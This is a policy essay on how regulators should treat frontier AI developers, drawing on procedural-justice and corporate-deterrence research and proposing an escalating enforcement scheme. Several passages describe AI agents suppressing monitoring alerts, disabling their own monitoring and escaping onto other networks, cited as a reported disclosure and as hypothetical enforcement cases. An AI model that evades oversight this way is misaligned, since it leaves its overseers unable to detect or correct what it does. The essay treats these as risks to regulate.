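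If respectful treatment is worth $3 million to a developer, it makes almost no difference when breaking the rule is worth $500 million. Fair treatment could therefore do a good deal to get developers to report incidents fully or repeat a doubtful test, but it is much less likely to make them give up a very profitable release.

### Does the theory apply to companies?

Most of Tyler's evidence comes from individuals' dealings with the police and courts. Some of it is experimental, including a randomised field study of traffic stops in Queensland, cited by Rorie and colleagues, in which fair procedures by the police promoted compliance. That answers the objection that surveys cannot show cause, but only for drivers. Developers' dealings with regulators are different because they go through lawyers, whereas a driver deals with a police officer alone and in person.

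Rorie and colleagues tested the theory on people who handled environmental matters for American companies. Respondents read short stories about a manager who either broke an environmental rule or did more than the law required, and said how likely they were to act the same way. They also said how much they valued fair procedure and whether people should obey laws they disagree with. About 12% of those the researchers could contact took part.

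These attitudes made little difference to most of the answers, and mattered mainly when the manager in the story had received an order from the environmental agency. People who thought they should obey a law even against their own judgment were less likely to say they would ignore the order. That belief had no clear effect on whether they said they would mislabel hazardous waste or discharge toxins. Those who valued voice were more willing to tighten security around toxic chemicals.

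The researchers suggest that fairness matters when companies deal with officials directly. This is encouraging for AI, where a few developers will deal with the same regulators repeatedly. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results. Across the five stories, they made 38 comparisons between an attitude and an answer, and four were statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance. They also asked respondents about their general values, not about how any regulator had treated them, so the survey provides little evidence about what would happen if a regulator began to behave more fairly.

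A more basic difficulty is that a corporation cannot itself feel unfairly treated, although its managers can, and they can act on their resentment in ways that harm others. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing home association, who said that an operator who thought a fine was unfair would take the money from food or medical supplies. The manager of an AI company could similarly cut the safety team's budget and blame the regulator.

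Employees also decide how carefully a company follows its rules. *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) describes two studies by Tyler and Steven Blader, one of corporate bankers and one of a large, varied sample of American employees. Staff followed rules more when they thought the company's rules were legitimate and its values matched their own. These beliefs came mainly from fair treatment at work, and they had more influence than rewards and punishments. In an earlier workplace study by Tyler and Blader, rewards and punishments explained only about 10% of the differences in employees' behaviour.

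Tyler and Blader (2005), in *Can businesses effectively regulate employee conduct?*, distinguish between employees following rules because they are watched and following them because they want to. A frontier developer needs staff who want to follow the rules, because no manager can check every test an engineer runs or every warning an engineer ignores. Heavy surveillance can also make staff feel distrusted, which is a reason for a company to explain its monitoring to them, but hardly a reason to leave dangerous models unmonitored.

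In his studies of employees, Tyler assumes that a company's leaders want their staff to follow the rules. He sets aside firms whose leaders encourage misconduct for profit, where a loyal workforce could make matters worse. In Rorie and colleagues' survey, people were more willing both to break the rules and to go beyond what the law required when a supervisor had asked them to. An engineer who respects the regulator may still hide a bad result if the chief executive wants it hidden. So a regulator has to deal fairly with the people who decide on releases as well as with the safety staff it usually meets.

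Tyler thinks his argument applies to corporate leaders too, but the studies of employees did not test that. The nursing home study comes closer because it questioned the person in charge of each home, but a nursing home is much smaller than OpenAI. No study yet shows that treating the leaders of a very rich company fairly makes them give up a large profit.

### Fair treatment and regulatory capture

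A regulator that listens to companies may end up serving their interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for technical information, hope to work for them later, or spend so much time with them that they stop noticing other points of view. All of this could easily happen in AI, where developers pay far more than governments and know their models best.

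Inspectors can trust firms without being captured by them. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) found that compliance improved more in nursing homes where inspectors trusted the management. The inspectors still used judgment, intervening more in untrustworthy homes at risk of slipping into poor care. But they may have trusted managers who were already likely to improve, so the study does not show that trust caused the improvement.

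Some parts of procedural justice make capture harder. A regulator that must give written reasons has to justify favours as well as penalties. If it treats similar companies alike, it cannot quietly give one of them an easier test. The risk of capture comes mostly from voice, the opportunity to be heard, because developers can afford to attend every meeting, unlike the people their models might harm.

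Australia's nursing home system had a partial remedy, a review panel with members from industry, government and a consumer group. Homes rarely used it, so there is little evidence of whether it worked. An AI regulator could set up a similar panel and let both developers and outsiders bring cases. The regulator could also publish a record of its meetings with each company, rotate the officials who supervise the company, and ban those officials from working for it for a year or two after they leave government. A very long ban would discourage experts from working for the government.

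Officials should be ready to act against a company that has been cooperative. Outsiders can't tell whether a regulator has been captured or rightly trusts a good company until something goes wrong, and by then it may be too late. It would help if someone outside the team that supervises a developer occasionally reviewed decisions that favoured the developer.

### Three cases from 2026

By Tyler's criteria, the June order was weakest on reasons, because the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official gave a different kind of explanation two days later, blaming the company's reaction to concerns about Fable and saying its "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic may have been reckless, but it could not answer that charge when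 the order arrived because the charge was not in the order.

Vague reasons also made the government's motives easier to doubt. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, reported that the restrictions surprised analysts and technology experts, and the headline raised the possibility that security was a pretext. The government could have reduced that suspicion by testing rival models for the same weakness and publishing the results. By the end of the month it was also pressing for limits on OpenAI's latest model, which at least suggests that Anthropic was not its only concern. But equal treatment did not satisfy critics. Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, described growing opposition to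 an abrupt change of policy.

The order did not produce the defiance that Tyler's theory might predict, but the company was preparing to go public and had strong reasons to cooperate whatever it thought of the process. Unfairness may do harm that is harder to see. For example, staff who think officials are arbitrary may tell them less about the next weakness they find.

OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out concerns consistency. A prosecutor with limited staff cannot sue everyone at once, and starting with OpenAI is fair if its conduct was worse or its public assurances more misleading. The California Attorney General has at least set out detailed grounds that OpenAI can contest in court. The document calls the company's public statements "self-serving", which is hardly courteous, but the nursing home study suggests that courtesy matters less than having a chance to influence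 the decision.

The state could answer the charge of unequal treatment by explaining which incidents lead it to sue and by putting the same questions to Anthropic and Meta. According to Boone, the state cites OpenAI's disclosure that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state can legitimately use a company's published findings against it, but if it looks hard only at developers that publish their failures, less open rivals will escape similar scrutiny.

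The EU's structured dialogue comes closest to the kind of voice that predicted improvement in Australian nursing homes, because a provider can propose a way to reduce a risk before the Commission demands one. But the Australian inspectors held a meeting after every inspection, while the AI Office can choose whether to open a dialogue. Making the dialogue routine, except in emergencies, would prevent the suspicion that some providers get a private conversation and others a formal request. The AI Office would also need to publish what it agreed and why, leaving out security details, so that outsiders could judge whether it had conceded too much.

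### Fairness when there are only hours to decide

A nursing home had six weeks to object to a report. An official who thinks a model is helping people attack hospitals cannot wait that long, but can still give the developer a few hours' notice if the expected harm is small enough. Suppose a mistaken shutdown would cost $200 million, and a four-hour hearing beforehand would lower the chance of that mistake from 30% to 20%. The hearing would then reduce the expected loss from a mistaken shutdown by $20 million. If continued access causes an expected $1 million of damage an hour, officials should hold the hearing first, because the damage over four hours would be only $4 million. At $10 million an hour, the damage would be $40 million, so they should stop the model first and hear the company afterwards.

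Officials will not know these figures precisely, so they should agree much of the procedure in advance. An emergency order could work like this:

| When | What the regulator does | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before any emergency | Publishes the grounds for an order and names an independent reviewer | Names engineers and lawyers whom officials can reach at any hour |
| First hour | Gives notice, describes the danger and shares the evidence | Tries to reproduce the fault |
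| Within four hours | Decides, gives short written reasons and says what would end the order | Offers a narrower remedy, such as blocking one use of the model |
| Within a day | Starts running the same test on comparable models | Submits its own results |
| Within three days | Defends the order before the reviewer | Appeals, while the order stays in force |

If the danger is too great for even an hour's notice, the regulator can issue the order immediately and count the time from then. The reasons need only fill a page, and should cover what the model can do, who might misuse it and why a milder measure would not be enough. If part of the evidence is secret, officials can show that part to company staff with security clearances and to the reviewer. The company's other staff would have to accept a summary, which is easier if they trust the reviewer.

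Equal treatment requires the regulator to test comparable models promptly and restrict any that pose the same danger, but not to stop every model at once.

The order should expire after three days unless the reviewer confirms it, so that an official cannot keep a model off the market by doing nothing. The reviewer must be independent of the officials who issued the order but know enough about AI to understand the evidence. If the reviewer is not ready to decide, one short extension would be safer than letting a dangerous model return because somebody missed a deadline.

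A clear condition for ending the order may matter even more than the appeal. A New Jersey inspector explained to Makkai and Braithwaite why nursing homes rarely challenged a ban on new admissions: "As soon as you fix this, it's lifted." The homes concentrated on fixing the fault because that was the quickest way to end the ban. A developer would have the same incentive if officials named the test its model had to pass.

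## A mix of measures for frontier developers, tested on three cases

Regulators seldom use one measure at a time, so they need to know whether a combination works better than fines or inspections alone. Two reviews by largely the same group of criminologists examined this. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies of how laws, penalties and regulators affect corporate crime. The studies varied so much that the team could calculate only 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

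The table shows average correlations from studies that compared people or companies at one point in time. A positive number means less offending, and the brackets give the range in which the true figure probably lies.

| Measure | Effect on individuals | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties alone | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.19) | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.06) |
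| Several measures together | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.19) | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22) |

Only the combinations had a significant effect on both individuals and companies. But for companies, the range for penalties alone overlaps most of the range for combinations, so the review does not show that combinations work better than penalties alone. The effect is also small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in companies' offending.

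The results for combinations of measures come from five samples of individuals and six of companies, and none of the studies followed the same people or companies over time. An agency that uses several measures may also have more money or supervise firms that are already more inclined to comply, and either could explain higher compliance. Among the studies of individuals, combinations had a weaker effect in experiments than in other designs, which suggests that factors other than the measures may explain part of the effect in those other designs.

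Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, analysed 80 effects from 58 studies and again found that only combinations of measures consistently deterred both individuals and companies. They also thought that regular inspections might do a lot of good if the agency also educated or cooperated with the industry. The two reviews share four authors and probably many of the same studies, so the later one adds little independent support. In an evidence map, the research funder 3ie reports high confidence in the earlier review, by Simpson and colleagues, and low confidence in the later one. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) acknowledges that the underlying studies had limits for most of the tests, even though the results favour Braithwaite's own enforcement pyramid.

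The reviews therefore give modest support for using several measures. They don't show which ones a regulator should choose or in what order, because they grouped together all studies that covered more than one kind of measure.

### Five steps

No regulator has tried the design below, which is inferred from the evidence on mills, taxpayers, auditors and banks. Its deadlines and percentages are judgements that a legislature could reasonably change. It assumes a national regulator with powers set by statute.

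| Step | Trigger | Who decides, and how fast | Appeal | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and audit | None; they apply to every developer all year | Examiners work inside each company, and the regulator assigns an auditor every year | The company can reject an auditor that has a conflict of interest | After a clean year, examiners repeat fewer tests, but always some |
| Correction notice | A breach the company can repair before it does serious harm | The head of the supervising team; 10 working days to supply a document, 30 days to fix a safeguard | A senior official outside the team, within five days | The notice ends when an examiner confirms the repair |
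| Fine | A missed deadline, the same breach twice in a year, or concealment | A separate enforcement panel, within 60 days | A court | The company's record is clear after a year without a breach |
| Limit on a named model or on growth | An unsafe model, a second fine in a year, or concealment that leaves officials unable to judge the company's models | The head of the regulator, within hours in an emergency and otherwise within a week | An independent reviewer, within three days | The company passes a test named in the order; examiners must respond within 14 days |
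| Withdrawal | The company disobeys a limit, or no limit would contain the danger | The head of the regulator; the order lapses after 72 hours unless the regulator asks a court to extend it | The court, then higher courts | Supervised use by a small team, then wider internal use, then sale |

Much of this resembles *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. The law would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This threshold is better than one based on revenue because it includes a start-up that has a powerful model but no sales.

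Under the blueprint, the government would also set minimum standards for every safety framework, so that developers could not escape larger fines by promising less. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a similar recommendation that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards.

Under ARI's plan, a developer that demonstrates a stronger precaution can prompt the government to require it of every developer in the next review. A careful company might welcome this, since its rivals would have to take the same precaution. A less careful one might keep quiet about a useful precaution so that it could drop it later, which is another reason to have examiners on site.

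Inspection comes first because it makes fines more effective. Suppose a company caught breaking a rule must give up what it gained and also pay a fine. Doubling the chance of catching and proving the breach, from one in four to one in two, then lets the same fine deter a gain three times as large.

ARI models its examiners on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. It wants them to test models, which can show that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, and to inspect safety practices, which can show that the company never ran the test. Putting a team of eight at each of five to ten developers would take 40 to 80 people, more than the 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit. The regulator would assign the outside auditor and pay it from a fee on all developers, because auditors in Gujarat told the truth more often when their clients neither chose nor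 paid them.

The correction period is for companies that made a mistake or misread a vague duty, and it gives them no reason to start fighting the regulator. It has to be short because a month's delay can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer. A company could use it only once a year for the same duty, because easy forgiveness lets repeat offenders profit.

ARI's blueprint does not give amounts for fines. A ceiling of 5% of annual turnover, calculated as four times the latest quarter's turnover, would keep up with a fast-growing company better than the EU's ceiling does. For Anthropic, it would be $3.4 billion. If the company also had to surrender its gain from the breach, a fine of that size would deter breaches worth up to about $1.1 billion to it at a one-in-four chance of having to pay, and up to $3.4 billion at a one-in-two chance. A start-up with little or no turnover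 would need a ceiling based on its training costs.

A limit on one model or on growth comes before withdrawal because officials are more likely to use it and the company can end it by fixing the fault. Examiners have a 14-day deadline so that the limit doesn't last for years like the cap on Wells Fargo.

The regulator should restrict a model at once if it could no longer prevent the harm after the correction period. This applies when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, or when an agent is already loose on other companies' networks. The regulator should leave any punishment to the enforcement panel. It should also have to approve the release of any frontier model's weights, because no later step can undo the release. An official who skips a step should have to explain why in writing, so that the exception does not become routine.

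### A safety report that comes four weeks late

Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $36.5 billion starts selling a model on a Monday and publishes the safety report four weeks later. SB 53 requires that report before release, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

An examiner asks for the report on Monday and sends a correction notice on Tuesday. Ten working days later the company still has not published the report, so a daily fine begins. At 1% of the company's average daily revenue, the fine is $1 million a day, and the company owes $12 million by the time it does publish. Under SB 53 it would owe at most $1 million, and only if the state took it to court and won.

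The reason for the delay matters more than its length. If the engineers finished testing before the release but the lawyers were slow to approve the text, $12 million is more than enough. If the tests were unfinished, the company was selling a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the regulator should bar new customers until the results are in. Outsiders can't tell these situations apart, so the design depends on examiners who can see the test records.

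A company might also publish a thin report in the second week to avoid the fine. The examiner would have to decide whether the report was good enough, and the two sides could argue about wording, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Minimum standards narrow that argument but can't eliminate it. The duty to report also covers modified models, and a developer may modify a model every week, so the regulator would have to say in advance which changes count.

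### Twenty incidents that nobody reported

Another developer knows of 30 serious incidents in a year and reports 10 of them. According to Brookings, SB 53 requires developers to report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

An examiner who can read the company's incident log will probably find an unreported incident quickly, since three entries picked at random have a 97% chance of including at least one. At that chance of discovery, a fine of about $103 million is enough to make not reporting unprofitable, even if it saves the company $100 million.

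The company gets no correction period, because otherwise it could safely wait to report incidents until someone noticed. It gets a hearing, where it will probably argue that many of the 20 incidents were not serious. If the panel agrees about eight of them, it fines the company for the other 12 and publishes its interpretation so that other developers know what to report. The regulator also holds back the company's next model until an auditor has checked the whole year's log, since officials can no longer rely on the company's other reports.

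The company would have paid less if it had come forward before the examiner looked, which gives companies a reason to report themselves. ARI would go further and never penalise a company solely for a truthful disclosure. But its blueprint would still leave developers open to lawsuits under other laws, such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

A more serious weakness is that the duty covers only incidents the company knows about. A rival with poor monitoring might have had the same 30 incidents, noticed ten and reported all ten. It would have a perfect reporting record, while the company that watched its agents more closely paid a fine. Examiners could correct for this by staging harmless escapes and counting how many each company detects. A company that misses 12 of 20 should get a correction notice even if its reports are complete.

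### A model that keeps running after an order to stop

In the hardest case, a model disables its own monitoring during an internal test. The regulator orders the developer to stop running the model, except by a small supervised team working on the fault. Two weeks later, an examiner finds that other engineers are still using the model to design its successor.

The design borrows the 72-hour rule from ARI's blueprint, so the regulator will already have gone to court by then. Once the government asks for an extension, the order stays in force while the court decides, but lapses if the court takes too long. To uphold the order, the court needs substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Executives who ignore an order the court has upheld risk punishment for contempt. The regulator can also tell any cloud company that rents computers to the developer to cut off the model.

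A developer that owns its data centres is harder to stop. A company with a million chips could run the model on a thousand of them, or 0.1% of its computing, and an examiner might not notice. Engineers could also retrain a copy slightly and call it a different model. The order would therefore have to cover copies and models derived from the original, and examiners would need direct access to the records of what each group of chips was doing.

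Shutting down a model abruptly could create a new danger if the company relied on it to monitor its other agents. California's November recommendations include requiring companies to develop verified shutdown procedures for their models, and the state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Rehearsing a shutdown would show whether an older model could take over the monitoring.

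ARI would also require safety frameworks to state when a company must stop developing or using a model. If the company and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work would stop until they settle it. That might prevent a standoff like this one, but it would let an official halt a model just by disagreeing with the company. Such a halt should therefore also expire unless a reviewer confirms it.

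The design is weakest against a company that believes a few more weeks with the model will win the race. Such a company may accept any fine, and the regulator has no harsher order to give. Officials would then have to take physical control of the computers, with help from the police or the company's power supplier. California's recommendations would let the state act earlier by capping recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Examiners could more easily enforce a cap already in place than take a model away from a company that had come to depend on it.

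### Would something simpler work?

Disclosure alone is the cheapest alternative. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma that favours it. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. Disclosure gives officials evidence for better rules, and Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute makes a similar case for starting there. But disclosure is less useful if nobody can check it. Brundage (2026) writes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. ARI quotes Governor Newsom himself as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The design keeps disclosure and adds someone to check what companies disclose.

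Another option is to make developers liable for harm and require them to insure against it. Suppose a developer has to carry $100 billion of cover, and its insurer puts the chance of a total loss at one in 1,000 a year. The annual premium will be at least $100 million. If a safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve the risk, the premium should fall by $50 million, so the developer will buy the safeguard. No official has to order it, and an insurer that is too lenient puts its own money at risk.

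This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard halves the risk. Insurers learn to price risks from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. The policy also does nothing about damage above $100 billion. Insurance would better suit smaller and more common harms, such as break-ins at other companies, because claims would soon show which developers were careless. A regulator could require insurance for those harms alongside the design.

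Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, has proposed that the government license private overseers. Joining the scheme would be voluntary. As an incentive, developers that joined and met an overseer's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies can hire experts faster and pay them more than a government can, and competition between overseers could produce better tests.

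It also removes a reason for developers to do more than the overseer asks. Suppose a developer without this protection expects to pay $100 million in damages on average, and its engineers know of a $20 million precaution that would halve this. It would take the precaution, because doing so saves $50 million in damages. A protected developer would not, unless the overseer knew about the precaution and required it. Overseers that compete for developers' business would also be tempted to ask for less, as Gujarat's auditors were.

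ARI would use private verifiers without these incentives. Government examiners would do all the work at first. As capable verifiers appeared, each developer would choose one for each area of risk while the government continued its own examinations. Later the government would assign a second verifier and do only part of the work itself. Passing would not protect a developer from lawsuits. ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's income from any one developer. With five developers, however, a verifier that had no other business could not meet a limit below 20%.

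California has started to build a private system for checking AI. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills in September. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes SB 813's scheme as voluntary, whereas the November recommendations would make independent checks compulsory.

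Finding independent people may be harder than writing the rules, because developers, governments and auditors are all hiring from the same small group. Ball has since joined OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report with Singer and Ziosi, is now at Anthropic. Another of its writers has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't discredit anyone's earlier work. ARI's blueprint would restrict such moves for both government examiners and private verifiers.

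Requiring a license for every release is the strongest alternative to this design, because it stops a dangerous model before anyone outside the developer can use it, but it also delays safe models. If five developers each release four major models a year, every review takes a month, and each month of delay costs $500 million per model, the delays would cost developers $10 billion a year. Licensing would be worth that cost if it removed a one-in-100 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The cost to society is probably lower, because part of what a developer earns from an early release is business taken from rivals, whose releases would also be delayed.

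However, a licence is only as good as the test a model must pass to get it. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases, using criteria it has not specified. Developers learn little about safety from such a refusal. Licensing releases also does not by itself cover models that a company uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack began with such a model. A country that wanted to license every release would still need examiners inside the companies. Because these examiners would have been testing the model since training, a review might take days instead of a month.
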